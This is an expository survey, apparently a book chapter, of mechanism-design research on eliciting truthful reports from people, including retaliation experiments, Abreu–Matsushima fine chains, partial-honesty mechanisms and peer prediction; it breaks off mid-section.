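Aghion and colleagues had made revenge expensive. A buyer who lied and then rejected the counter-offer gave up 45 to reduce the seller's payoff by 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of harm. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) studied a version in which revenge was much cheaper. The seller first chose how much effort to put into improving the good, and the buyer could then announce any of a range of values. The mechanism was supposed to protect the seller's reward for her effort by making the buyer report truthfully.

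Buyers instead tended to understate the value slightly. Sellers seldom challenged these small lies, and buyers rejected 80% of counter-offers. After a rejection, both parties paid large fines and lost the trade. When Fehr and colleagues let people opt out of the mechanism, most pairs did.

The online appendix to the study's final version, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), gives an example in which revenge costs the buyer little. Suppose the good is worth 260 to him. He pays 190 if he announces this truthfully, but only 175 if he announces 240 and the seller doesn't challenge him. If she does, he pays a fine of 250 and can buy the good for 245. Rejecting this offer costs him only the 15 he would have gained from buying. It costs the seller 745, because she loses the price of 245 and the buyer's fine of 250, and must pay a fine of 250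 herself. He therefore gives up about two cents for every dollar she loses.

Aghion and colleagues estimate from this study's data that people were willing to pay between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from a seller who had justifiably challenged them. Taking a dollar cost more than this in the experiment where buyers nearly always accepted the counter-offer and less in the one where they usually rejected it, which helps explain the difference.

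A seller who expects the buyer to retaliate has good reason not to challenge a small lie. In the example, a challenge earns her 495 if the buyer accepts the counter-offer and −250 if he rejects it. She earns 175 if she doesn't challenge, so challenging pays only if the chance of rejection is below 43%. At a rejection rate of 80%, a challenge would lose her 101 on average.

Random mistakes can't easily explain the rejections. If buyers were careless, they would also have accepted many counter-offers that the theory says they should reject. Two weeks before the experiment, Fehr and colleagues also gave people a questionnaire on their willingness to retaliate. Buyers who scored highly were significantly more likely to tell small lies, perhaps because they knew they would reject a counter-offer and expected sellers to realise it.

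This behaviour comes closer to a deceptive equilibrium than the lies told out of fear. Buyers expected small lies to go unchallenged, sellers expected buyers to reject counter-offers, and both were largely right. Their behaviour resembles the Nash equilibrium in which the buyer threatens to reject any counter-offer, except that resentment made the threat believable. It still wasn't collusion. The seller loses 15 whenever she lets the buyer announce 240 instead of 260, and she accepts the loss because she would lose more by challenging the lie.

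The lies weren't reliably profitable for buyers either. In the 2021 article's main experiment, sellers challenged about 20% of small lies. At that rate, a buyer in the example who announced 240 and rejected every counter-offer would earn 18 on average, compared with 70 for telling the truth and going unchallenged. The lie would earn more than the truth only if sellers challenged it less than 5% of the time.

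Changing the incentives reduced some problems but left or created others. In one version, Fehr and colleagues lowered the ordinary prices to give buyers a stronger reason to tell the truth. Buyers told fewer small lies and sellers challenged more of them, but buyers still rejected many counter-offers, and only 35% of pairs kept the mechanism when they could opt out. In another version, they greatly reduced the fines. Buyers still rejected 65% of counter-offers after small lies, and many now told very large lies and accepted the counter-offer. Lying this way makes sense for a buyer who expects a challenge even if he tells the truth, since the lowest announcement brings the lowest counter-offer. Only 34.5% of announcements were truthful, and 36% of pairs kept the mechanism. Fear and retaliation can therefore both affect behavior in the same mechanism, and a change that weakens one may let the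 other influence behavior.

### Having both parties report first

For the 2021 article, Fehr and colleagues designed a mechanism that uses the seller's resentment to encourage her to challenge a lying buyer. The buyer and seller announce the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the corresponding price. If they disagree, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge the buyer's announcement. A seller who told the truth has a grievance when she makes that decision, because she was fined for the buyer's lie.

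The seller also has less to lose by challenging. Under the old rules, with fines of 250, a seller who expects the buyer to reject the counter-offer gives up 425 by challenging, the price of 175 plus her fine. Under the new rules she has already paid the fine, so she gives up only 175. The challenge costs the buyer 335 in both cases, so the seller's cost for each dollar he loses falls from $1.27 to 52 cents. Fehr and colleagues report that the new mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

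However, comparing two reports brings back the problem of matching lies. The online appendix gives an example in which the good is worth 260, the only possible announcements are 240 and 260, and the seller's fine is 100. If the seller expects the buyer to announce 240, she can do the same and receive 175. If she announces 260 instead, she pays the fine and must then either accept the price of 175 anyway or make a challenge that the buyer will reject. Matching the lie can therefore be her best choice, and the buyer prefers paying 175 to paying 190.

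Honest reporting can also be an equilibrium in the same game, so the parties' expectations about each other's announcements matter again. The truth could help them by serving as a natural reference report. But the high rate of truth-telling doesn't show that the mechanism worked for this reason, because the seller's greater readiness to challenge could also have produced that rate.

The Simultaneous Report mechanism in *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) also starts with simultaneous reports. It has two stages and can fully implement any rule for choosing outcomes when the parties have complete information. The proof assumes only that people initially expect each other to be rational, expect others to expect this, and so on. They need not keep these beliefs after a surprising move. This matters because the older mechanism relies on a buyer trusting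 a seller's rationality, and noise makes it hard to know what a challenge means.

Chen and colleagues also prove that their mechanism still works when agents are slightly unsure of the state. In their experiments, it was good at inducing truth-telling with both complete and incomplete information. It led to efficient investment when both parties could invest before trading, and it outperformed several earlier mechanisms on honesty and efficiency. People were willing to use it when they had a choice, unlike most pairs in the retaliation study. Its rules are meant to leave no deceptive equilibrium, so its success supports making later stages simpler and safer more than it supports the idea that truth is a focal point.

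## Can a chain of small fines override a focal point?

Large fines caused much of the trouble in the buyer–seller experiments, but Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, showed that a designer can often use arbitrarily small fines. Their mechanism divides the decision into many pieces and asks each agent for a separate announcement on each one. Whoever is first to depart from a reference report pays a fine. Each piece is worth so little that even a small fine outweighs anything an agent could gain by departing on that piece.

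### A case with three pieces

Suppose two players each choose red or blue. Each gets $6 if both choose red, $3 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Matching on either colour is an equilibrium, but the designer wants both players to choose blue.

The designer splits the game into three pieces, each worth a third of the original. Each player writes down three colours, one for each piece, without seeing the other's list. In each piece, matching on red pays $2 and matching on blue pays $1. A player pays a fine of $2.50 if their first red comes earlier than the other player's, and both pay if their first reds come at the same point. The table shows what a player earns with four of the eight possible lists.

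| Player's own list | Other plays red, red, red | Other plays blue, red, red | Other plays blue, blue, red | Other plays blue, blue, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, red | 3.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 | −2.50 |
| Blue, red, red | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Blue, blue, red | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Blue, blue, blue | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the other players do. The all-red list is strictly dominated because starting with one blue earns more in every column, so a rational player will never use it. If each player knows that the other is rational, both can cross out the first row and the first column.

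One blue was better than two only against an all-red opponent. With the all-red list eliminated, two blues earn more in every remaining column. Eliminating "blue, red, red" then makes three blues better than two. The other four lists, such as "red, blue, red", drop out by the same reasoning. Only the all-blue list survives this procedure, which is called iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each player earns $3 and nobody pays a fine.

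The fine works if it is larger than the payoff from matching on red in a single piece. With 100 pieces, a match on red is worth 6 cents, so a fine of 7 cents is enough. But the argument then takes 100 rounds of elimination instead of three. Each round requires more of the players, who must be rational, know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on. If both ignored the argument and chose red throughout, they would earn $5.93 each instead of $3.

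### Where the truth comes in

In the colour game, the designer knows in advance which list to reward. A designer who wants to learn the truth needs a reference report that depends on it. The mechanism obtains this report through a question that agents want to answer honestly for their own sake.

Suppose three farmers know whether the coming season will be wet or dry, and a council wants to pay drought relief only if it will be dry. Relief is worth 100 to each farmer, so in a wet year they would all like to claim a drought. The council asks each farmer which season is coming and supplies seed to suit the answer. The right seed is worth 10 more than the wrong seed. The council also asks the same question 20 more times, and it pays every farmer 5, a twentieth of the relief, each time at least two of them answer "dry". The farmers submit all 21 answers at the same time.

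The reference report is whatever most farmers said when asking for seed. A farmer pays 6 for being the first to depart from it, or for tying for first, plus 0.10 for each answer after the seed request that differs from it. In a wet year, a farmer who asks for dry-season seed loses 10 and saves at most 8 in penalties, so the request is strictly dominated. Once everyone knows that the reference will be "wet", answering "dry" to the first relief question is also dominated. If another farmer answers "dry", joining in gains at most 5 and costs 6.10. If nobody else does, a single "dry" answer brings no relief and costs at least 0.10. The same argument then applies to each later question in turn.

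The general version doesn't need seed. With a small probability, the designer ignores the rest of the mechanism and lets one player's first answer choose the outcome, in a way that makes honesty that player's best choice. Abreu and Matsushima proved that, with three or more players and very weak conditions on their preferences, this kind of mechanism can virtually implement any rule for choosing outcomes. "Virtually" means that, because of this small probability, the designer gets the intended outcome almost always. Their mechanisms are finite and don't use integer games, and the result also holds when players randomise.

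This result doesn't apply to the two inspectors, because no equivalent of the seed would make them reveal a good's grade. A chain of fines could make them both report grade 1 every time, but it couldn't make their reports follow the true grade.

### The dispute over the red equilibrium

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that people would behave as the elimination argument predicts. Their example was a coordination game like the one above, in which the red equilibrium is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. They suspected that players would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point". Red is focal here because of its payoffs, since the colours themselves give no reason to prefer it.

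The objection is plausible because the chain of reasoning is long. A player might accept every step but doubt that the other player would follow all 100. Each step also involves very little money, while if both players abandon the argument, each earns nearly twice as much.

Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A Response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, replied that conventional decision theory already accepts iterative reasoning of this kind. They also argued that having players submit complete lists at the same time avoids a well-known puzzle about common knowledge of rationality. The puzzle arises when players move in turn, because one may see the other make a move that no rational player would make and then have to decide what to believe about the other's later moves. They added that a designer could teach people how to solve a mechanism that requires a long chain of reasoning.

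Neither side had evidence about real players. Glazer and Rosenthal "would hesitate to give long odds" on the mechanism's success, while Abreu and Matsushima had a "gut instinct" that it would not do badly.

### Students stopped after about four blues

Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested the dispute with 90 students at Pennsylvania State University. Matching on red throughout was worth 480 points, compared with 240 for blue. When 12 pairs played the game once without any mechanism, 22 of the 24 players chose red.

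The researchers then divided the game into 4, 8 or 12 pieces, with 30 students in each version. The fine was always 90 points. This made all-blue the only outcome to survive elimination with 8 or 12 pieces, but not with 4, because a match on red was worth 120 points in the 4-piece version. After a practice round, everyone played 14 rounds for money, each against a new anonymous opponent.

With 8 or 12 pieces, almost nobody played as predicted. Only one list in 30 was entirely blue in the last seven rounds, and students showed no sign of learning to play all-blue. They still responded to the fine, since at least 95% of lists in every version included some blue. Students usually started with blue, then switched to red for the rest of the list. By the last seven rounds, fewer than 3% of lists broke this pattern.

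The number of blues was three or four in every version. More pieces should have strengthened the mechanism, but they only reduced blue's share of the game. Sefton and Yavaş concluded that people work through about four steps of the argument and then stop.

The payoffs suggest that a player could also understand the whole argument and still stop at four. With 8 pieces, delaying the switch to red by one piece gains at least 30 points if the opponent hasn't switched earlier, but loses 60 points if they have. Delaying is therefore a mistake for a player who thinks the opponent is more than one-third likely to have switched already. The stakes were also small, since 30 points were worth 7.5 cents. Two players who both switched after four blues earned 270 points each, compared with 240 for all-blue.

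The 4-piece version had the opposite result. All-blue became more common over time, and in the final round 29 of 30 students chose it. This is surprising because all-red was still an equilibrium and gave each player 390 points after the fine. The fine may have made red too risky. A student who opened with one blue before switching to red lost 30 points against an all-red opponent but gained at least 60 against an opponent who also opened with blue. All-red was therefore the better of these two lists only for someone at least two-thirds confident that the opponent would open with red. As blue spread, red also became risky at the end of the list, where a student who played a single red lost 150 points against an all-blue opponent.

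This result counts against the idea that people always reach the equilibrium that pays them most. It also fits the four-step explanation, because four steps are enough to reach all-blue when there are only four pieces.

### When the designer and the players want the same outcome

Glazer and Rosenthal's example gives the designer an odd goal, since the players would do better without any mechanism. Sefton and Yavaş therefore ran a second experiment, with another 90 students, on a game where blue was payoff-dominant but red was risk-dominant. Earlier experiments had found that people usually settle on red in this game, as the inhabitants of Myerson's poorer island settle on aggression. A fine of 160 points again made all-blue the only surviving outcome with 8 or 12 pieces but not with 4.

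| All-blue lists | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does theory predict only all-blue? | No | Yes | Yes |
| First experiment (red pays more) | 29 of 30 in the final round | Few | Few |
| Second experiment (blue pays more) | 43% over all paid rounds | 11 of 30 in the first paid round, none in the last | 38% over all paid rounds |

With 12 pieces, the mechanism did far better when it pointed towards the outcome that was best for the players. Here too, students chose a larger share of blues with 12 pieces than with 8. But even then, most lists included some red, and with 8 pieces all-blue died out. Doubts about what other people will do can therefore make the mechanism fail even when it isn't working against the best-paid equilibrium.

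Abreu and Matsushima recommended explaining the elimination argument to players, but Sefton and Yavaş had not explained it to the students. They worried that students might take an explanation as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. They also pointed out that an explanation helps only if each player believes that it has persuaded the others. In the second game, a designer could truthfully tell players that the fine would help them earn as much as possible without having to pay it, but in the first game, an honest designer would have to admit that the players were giving up half of what they could earn.

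### Moving in turn did not make it easier

Some theorists thought the problem might come from asking for all the announcements at once. Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, redesigned the mechanism so that agents announce in turn and see everything announced so far. The reference report comes at the end instead of the beginning, and the mechanism fines the last agent to depart from it instead of the first.

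In the colour game, this means fining whoever chooses red last. Suppose there are 10 pieces, a match on red is worth 20, a match on blue is worth 10 and the fine is 50. The second player moves last and chooses blue, because red would gain at most 20 and incur the fine. The first player can foresee this and so chooses blue on the move before, because red would go unmatched and incur the fine. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so both players choose blue at all 20 moves.

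Glazer and Perry considered this version more intuitive. It also removes the need for secrecy, which is hard to enforce when agents want to show each other their reports. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996) made the related argument that players who move in turn can learn from the order of moves which choices to compare first, whereas players who move simultaneously have to work out the order themselves.

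Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the two versions using these payoffs, with letters in place of colours. They ran five sessions of each version at Penn State, with 16 or 18 students per session. Students had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing three practice rounds and 14 paid ones, nearly always against a new opponent. The percentages of blue choices below are averages over each version's five sessions.

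| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 86 | 88 |
| Games that ended all-blue, first paid round | 0 of 43 | 3 of 44 |
| Games that ended all-blue, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Games that ended all-blue, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Blue choices, all paid rounds | 68% | 53% |
| Blue choices, last seven rounds | 75% | 58% |

The sequential version produced the predicted outcome less often overall, but the evidence that it was worse is weak because results varied so much between sessions. Only the difference in blue choices over the last seven rounds was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Still, the experiment does not support the claim that moving in turn makes the argument easier to follow.

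Katok and colleagues attribute both failures to students carrying the reasoning only a few steps past the first. Almost all students took the first step. In the simultaneous version, 95% of lists avoided the dominated choice of opening with red, and in the sequential version, 98% of second players avoided ending with it. But in early rounds students typically chose only three or four blues, at the start of the list in the simultaneous version and at the end in the sequential one. The sequential version may also have been at a disadvantage because it needs 20 steps of backward induction, two for each piece, while the simultaneous version needs only 10 rounds of elimination.

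Unlike the students in the 1996 experiment, these students chose blue more often as they gained experience, and by the end most of their choices were blue. This may be because the fine was larger relative to each piece. It was 2.5 times the value of a match on red, compared with 1.5 times in Sefton and Yavaş's 8-piece version.

Experience led different groups to different outcomes, however. Over the last seven rounds, 59% of games ended all-blue in one simultaneous session and none did in two others, although all three had the same instructions, payoffs and fine. A designer who relied on learning would therefore not know which outcome to expect.

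Playing repeatedly with the same partner may help more. Katok and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which the simultaneous mechanism worked better in this setting, although there it was meant to produce the highest-paying outcome of a stag hunt. With fixed partners, players can respond to what the other did last time instead of having to reason through the chain in advance. But fixed partners also have more opportunity to settle on a lie, which is a drawback for a designer who wants the truth.

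### How long can the chain be?

Later evidence suggests the limit is often lower than four steps. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, analysed data that Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had collected from people playing 200 games with three options per player and randomly chosen payoffs. People usually made the equilibrium choice when finding it took one or two rounds of elimination, but much less often when it took three or more.

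Alon and colleagues also studied how often elimination can solve a game. If payoffs are random and one player has two options, elimination leads to a single outcome in 75% of games when the other player also has two options, 35% when the other has ten, and 11% when the other has 100. The games it does solve tend to need more rounds as the number of options grows. These results make it more remarkable that Abreu and Matsushima could turn almost any goal into a solvable game. As Alon and colleagues point out, the results also make Abreu and Matsushima's suggestion of teaching people the solution more important, because few people would find it unaided.

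Suppose that in a wet year the council's farmers follow the argument through only the first four relief questions. They answer those four honestly and then claim a drought 16 times. Each collects 80 in relief and pays 7.60 in penalties, so the council pays most of the relief it meant to withhold. Splitting the relief into more parts would allow a smaller fine, but if the farmers still stopped after four questions, they would collect even more of the relief by lying.

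If the farmers had nothing to gain from relief, the same limit would do little harm. A farmer who followed the argument for only one step, or not at all, would have no reason to say "dry" in a wet year and could expect the others to say "wet". The fines would then support an answer that people were likely to give anyway. Because a focal point can defeat a mechanism whose only surviving outcome is a different one, truthful reports are more likely when the truth is the obvious answer than when a lie is.

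The colour experiments support the second half of this conclusion more directly than the first. Participants did not have to report a fact, so choosing red was not a lie, and red was attractive for its payoff rather than its meaning. Farmers may find it harder to write "dry" 16 times than students found it to circle "red". The workers in Brown and colleagues' experiment were more honest when the messages had their ordinary meanings.

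Newer mechanisms are meant to avoid long chains. Chen and colleagues' successful Simultaneous Report mechanism has only two stages, and Matsushima later designed mechanisms that need only a few rounds of elimination. Some of Matsushima's mechanisms rely on agents who slightly prefer to be honest.

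## How much does a slight preference for honesty add?

An inspector may report the truth because she expects her colleague to, or because she would rather not lie. The argument that truth is focal depends only on the first reason. The second can apply even if she expects everyone else to lie, but a designer who relies on it has to make sure that a lone honest person loses very little.

Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, define the weakest useful form of honesty. A partially honest person strictly prefers to report the truth unless, given what the others report, a lie would get her a better outcome, in which case she lies. In other models, a person has a slight dislike of lying, which she weighs against whatever she could gain from a lie.

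### The inspectors with a small cost of lying

Suppose each inspector earns $1 if their reports agree, and dislikes making a false report as much as losing 5 cents. If both plan to shift every grade one place along the scale, wrapping around at the end, an inspector who reports the true grade instead avoids the equivalent of a 5-cent loss but gives up $1. Neither inspector therefore gains by telling the truth alone, and the same holds for every other plan in which both reliably give the same wrong grade.

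A slight preference for honesty can remove an equilibrium only if it outweighs what a lone truth-teller would lose. It does when both inspectors choose their reports by rolling a die, because the true grade is then as likely to match the other report as any wrong grade. But a similar equilibrium replaces it, in which each inspector reports the true grade 12.5% of the time and each of the five wrong grades 17.5% of the time. A wrong grade is then more likely to match, by exactly enough to offset the discomfort of lying.

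The cost also breaks the tie between truth and the joint lies, since agreeing on a lie is now worth only 95 cents. But it does little to reassure an inspector who doubts her colleague. If there is one obvious lie, she must still be 47.5% confident that her colleague will tell the truth, down from 50%.

The same 5 cents matters far more when the inspectors report in sequence. The second inspector still copies the first one's report, because $1 outweighs 5 cents. The first therefore earns $1 whatever he reports, so even a slight dislike of lying leads him to tell the truth. Truthful reporting by both is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the second inspector doesn't mind lying. But a seller could get the first inspector to lie by offering him 6 cents.

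### Mechanisms that make honesty free

Dutta and Sen use the same principle with three or more agents. Each agent announces the state of the world, an outcome and a whole number. If all the agents, or all but one, announce the same state and an outcome that is right for it, the designer carries out that outcome. Otherwise, whoever named the highest number chooses the outcome.

If everyone announces the same false state, one person can switch to the truth without changing the outcome, so a partially honest person will. One such person is enough, and the designer doesn't need to know who it is. After she switches, any of the others could also announce something different and win the number contest. They will want to unless all but one of the people already have their favourite outcome. Dutta and Sen prove that a designer can fully implement any goal that accepts an outcome whenever all but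 one person rank it first, even if the goal violates Maskin's monotonicity condition.

The result depends on what people regard as a lie. An announcement of the state describes everyone's preferences, and Dutta and Sen's honest agent wants to report all of them truthfully. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018), in *Treading a fine line*, consider people who care about reporting only some of them truthfully. If one person's preferences place no limits on another's, the condition they derive is equivalent to Maskin's.

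The problem is harder with two agents, because a disagreement doesn't show which of them lied. Dutta and Sen prove that some goals can't be achieved even if both agents are partially honest. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, avoid this difficulty when the designer can punish one agent without affecting the other. Their mechanism could solve the energy authority's problem, in which Alice always wants gas and Bob always wants oil. The authority supplies the fuel that is right for the state Alice reports. It also asks Bob which state holds, and fines Alice if their answers differ.

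Suppose each consumer's preferred fuel is worth 30 to them and the other fuel is worth nothing. The fine is 40. Bob's distaste for lying lowers his payoff by 0.05 when he lies, and Alice has no such distaste. The table gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's, when oil is the right fuel.

| | Bob reports oil | Bob reports gas |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports oil** | 0, 30 | −40, 29.95 |
| **Alice reports gas** | −10, 0 | 30, −0.05 |

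Bob's answer can't change the fuel or his own bill, so he is 0.05 better off telling the truth whatever Alice does. If Alice realises this, she tells the truth too, because a false report would get her gas worth 30 and a fine of 40. The argument takes only two rounds of elimination. Holden and colleagues add that it still works when payoffs are slightly uncertain, whereas the Moore–Repullo mechanism does not.

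But Bob has so little at stake that other motives could easily determine his answer. If he bore Alice a grudge, he could cost her 40 by giving up 0.05. In the experiments on retaliation, some buyers gave up far more for each dollar they took from a seller than Bob would have to.

Ortner keeps the simple majority rule and uses no fines or number contests. Suppose five committee members know that a project is unsound. If all five call it sound, each can switch to the truth without changing the decision, and anyone who dislikes pointless lies will do so. But if three members want the project and only those three lie, each has a deciding vote. A slight preference for honesty doesn't stop them from lying, because the committee would reject the project if any of them told the truth.

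Ortner therefore considers only equilibria in which everyone's report remains their best choice even if one other person acts unpredictably. The three-person lie fails this test. If one of the two honest members also called the project sound, it would have four votes, and any one of the liars could tell the truth without affecting the decision. Unanimous truth passes, because one stray report leaves four truthful ones and no single member can change the result. With only three or four members, one stray report would give the others deciding votes, so the mechanism needs at least five. Ortner also finds that when groups play repeatedly and respond to each other's past choices, members tell the truth most of the time in the long run if they rarely make mistakes. Both results assume that every member dislikes pointless lies.

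### Announcements that agents can revise unseen

Matsushima (2008), in *Implementation and Social Influence*, tackles joint lies that a lone truth-teller would lose money by abandoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent makes an initial announcement.
2. Agents can revise their announcements at any time, as often as they like, without seeing what the others announce.
3. The procedure stops at a random moment. However long it has already lasted, it is equally likely to stop in the next minute.
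4. The designer acts on the announcements in force at that moment.

Matsushima uses no fines, and assumes that each agent does best by being honest if the others are honest, and feels less guilt about lying if someone else has lied first.

Suppose two inspectors plan to report the same lie from the start, and agreeing on it is worth $100 to each. One of them could start with the truth and switch to the lie a second later, so that the other lies first. If the procedure lasts an hour on average, the chance that it stops during that second is about 1 in 3,600, so the delay costs her less than 3 cents on average. If her relief at not lying first is worth less than that, she can shorten the delay to a tenth of a second. The other inspector has the same reason to wait a little longer than she does. Any plan that includes a lie must have a first liar, who would do better to wait, so the only equilibrium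 is for both to be honest throughout. This would still be true if agreeing on the lie were worth more than $100, but the delay would have to be shorter.

The initial announcement matters because it is the first chance anyone has to lie. It counts only if the procedure stops before the agent revises it, so an agent gives up almost nothing by starting honestly. The designer never uses it as a reference report for checking later announcements, whereas Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism determines fines by comparing later messages with the first ones.

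The argument requires guilt to fall quickly enough to outweigh the risk of the procedure stopping. Matsushima bases this assumption on psychological research into obedience and conformity. Secrecy also matters, because agents who could see each other's announcements would be playing something like a repeated game, which can have many equilibria. Inspectors would also have to reason through later and later starting times for the lie, whereas the students in Sefton and Yavaş's colour game usually stopped after about four steps.

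### A remote possibility of honesty

Matsushima (2022), in *Epistemological implementation of social choice functions*, shows that truth-telling can be the only equilibrium even if every participant is selfish and knows that the others are too, as long as their selfishness isn't common knowledge.

Suppose a good is faulty, and two agents each report a probability that it is. Each loses the square of the gap between their reports, so a selfish agent reports the number she expects from the other on average. An honest agent also dislikes giving probability to the false answer, so she reports slightly more. If her discomfort is 0.1 times that probability, she reports 5 percentage points more than she expects from the other.

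If agents expected each other to report 20%, an honest agent would report 25%. A selfish agent who thought her partner had a one in ten chance of being honest would report 20.5%. Another selfish agent might be sure that her partner was selfish but think he might suspect that she was honest. She would then expect him to report slightly more than 20%, so she would raise her own report.

If the lowest report that any agent might give were below 100%, an honest agent would not give it, because she reports more than she expects the other to report. A selfish agent would give it only if she were certain that the other would too. She would therefore have to be certain that the other is selfish, that the other is certain that she is selfish too, and so on. If selfishness is not common knowledge, this is impossible, so everyone reports 100%.

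Matsushima describes truth-telling as a natural focal point, but the mechanism removes the other equilibria instead of relying on people to ignore them. When three or more agents have a stake in the decision, the mechanism bases a chain of small fines on their probability reports. In one variant, agents also give a plain answer that they can revise for an hour. The designer later picks a random moment from that hour and acts on the answers in force then. An agent pays a fine if her initial plain answer differs from a neighbour's probability report, and the last person to change a plain answer pays a slightly smaller one. Everyone starts with the truth because initial answers are checked against these reports, and nobody changes an answer because nobody wants to be the last to do so.

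The incentives behind the first step are very weak. In the example, a selfish agent who should report 20.5% but stays at 20% loses only 0.000025 on average, which would be a quarter of a cent if the largest possible penalty were $100. A small chance that an agent has some other motive could also pull reports away from the truth, much as the defendant's friend did in Pei and Strulovici's example. Matsushima replies that reports will stay close to the truth as long as such motives matter less than honesty.

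### How honest are people in experiments?

In *An experiment on Nash implementation*, Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003) tested a mechanism like Maskin's with 60 students in Barcelona. The students played ten rounds in groups of three, which changed every round. In each round, everyone saw a coloured card and then reported its colour. If all three told the truth, one player got their favourite outcome, worth 1,500 pesetas, another got 1,000 and the third got 500. Players also named a preferred outcome and a number, which mattered only if all three reported different colours.

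In half of the sessions, a player who disagreed with the other two could also have to pay a fine of 100 or 200 pesetas. The fine applied only to players who would otherwise have had nothing to lose by disagreeing. Because it was a fine for disagreeing rather than for lying, an honest player could have to pay it too.

| | No fine | Fine for a lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports when truth paid the player best | 93% | 90% |
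| Truthful reports when truth paid the middle amount | 55% | 66% |
| Truthful reports when truth paid the player worst | 23% | 44% |
| All truthful reports | 57% | 67% |
| Groups that reached the intended outcome | 68% | 80% |

The overall rate of 57% averages over large differences. All three players had seen the same card, so the truth was equally obvious to each, and Cabrales and colleagues conclude from the differences that people weren't reporting the truth just because it was focal. The mechanism did better than its truth-telling rate suggests because two truthful reports were often enough. All three players told the truth in only about 13% of groups without the fine.

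The best evidence of honesty comes from the players who earned the least from the truth. If the best-paid player told the truth, these players earned 500 pesetas by also telling it, but either lie would have earned them about 750 on average, given how the other player usually behaved. Someone who was only partially honest would have lied, so the 23% who told the truth may have had a stronger preference for honesty. Cabrales and colleagues suggest a taste for truth-telling, perhaps because people thought the outcome was fair if everyone was honest. Some may have made mistakes, since 16% of the preferred outcomes that players named were not the best ones for them.

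Brown and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of a slight preference for honesty, because a beginner's report never affected her own pay. Falsely claiming to be an expert normally moved $2 from the designer's stand-in to the other worker. Changing the rules can't easily remove this kind of collusion. Building on a result by Rafael Repullo, Brown and colleagues show that any mechanism that works whatever the workers believe about each other also has the collusive equilibrium, because a beginner can always send the message an expert would send.

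The experiment included 159 people in 14 sessions at Texas A&M University, and each worker made ten reports that could count for money. Of 24 workers, 16 chose the "expert" option every time when the options had neutral labels, but only 4 of 24 did when they had to type "I am an expert". The typed wording raised the stand-in's average pay by about 90 cents, from $3.27, and reduced the two workers' combined pay by about $1.

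When beginners had to type the lie, 35% of their reports were still false, although a partially honest beginner would never have lied. Some probably cared more about helping the other worker than about telling the truth. Letting workers type "I decline to state", which made the false claim slightly risky, did not help further. Beginners then told the truth 51% of the time, lied 40% and declined to answer 9%.

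Many people will give up money to avoid lying. Brown and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond of ninety papers in which people could usually profit by misreporting something only they had seen, such as a die roll. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. But they were not trying to match anyone else's report, so they did not risk losing a payment for agreement by being honest.

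Honest people can also change what selfish people do. When there is one obvious lie, a selfish inspector should tell the truth if she is more than 50% confident that her colleague will. That threshold rises to 67% if a bribe equal to the fee rewards the lie. The 65% rate among Brown and colleagues' beginners is above the first threshold but below the second, and the 23% rate among Cabrales and colleagues' worst-paid players is below both. The 65% rate is also a high estimate, because those beginners gave up no money by being honest.

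## Can scoring reports against a peer make truth the best-paid equilibrium?

Yan's two analysts earn 1 each if they always report high demand, but only 2/3 on average if they are honest. A slight dislike of lying cannot make up that difference, so the designer has to change the payments. This is difficult when nobody will learn what the analysts saw, because the designer can only compare their reports with other reports.

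### Paying for forecasts

Peer scoring is adapted from scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to the probabilities they announced and what then happened. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to earn the most by announcing what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect to earn less from any other forecast.

Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and is paid the probability she gave to whatever happens. An honest forecast earns 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't, an average of 0.58. Announcing 100% earns 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.70, so she does better by exaggerating.

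The Brier rule, also called the quadratic rule, removes this temptation. It pays twice the probability she gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she announced. If she believes the chance of rain is p and announces q, her average pay is

1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(p − q)².

She controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. With p at 70%, she earns 0.58 on average by reporting honestly and 0.40 by announcing 100%. Another strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability she assigned to the actual outcome.

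### Betting on another person's report

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser adapted scoring rules to questions whose answers nobody can check. In their method, called peer prediction, the designer treats each person's report as a forecast of someone else's report and pays for its accuracy using a proper scoring rule. To do this, the designer must know the prior, the probability of each combination of experiences before anyone reports.

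Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, give the example of a restaurant that satisfies between 40% and 80% of its diners, with every rate in that range equally likely. A diner who enjoyed the meal puts the probability that another diner is satisfied at 62%, while a diner who didn't enjoy it puts it at 57%. The designer therefore treats a report of "satisfied" as a forecast of 62% and a report of "dissatisfied" as a forecast of 57%.

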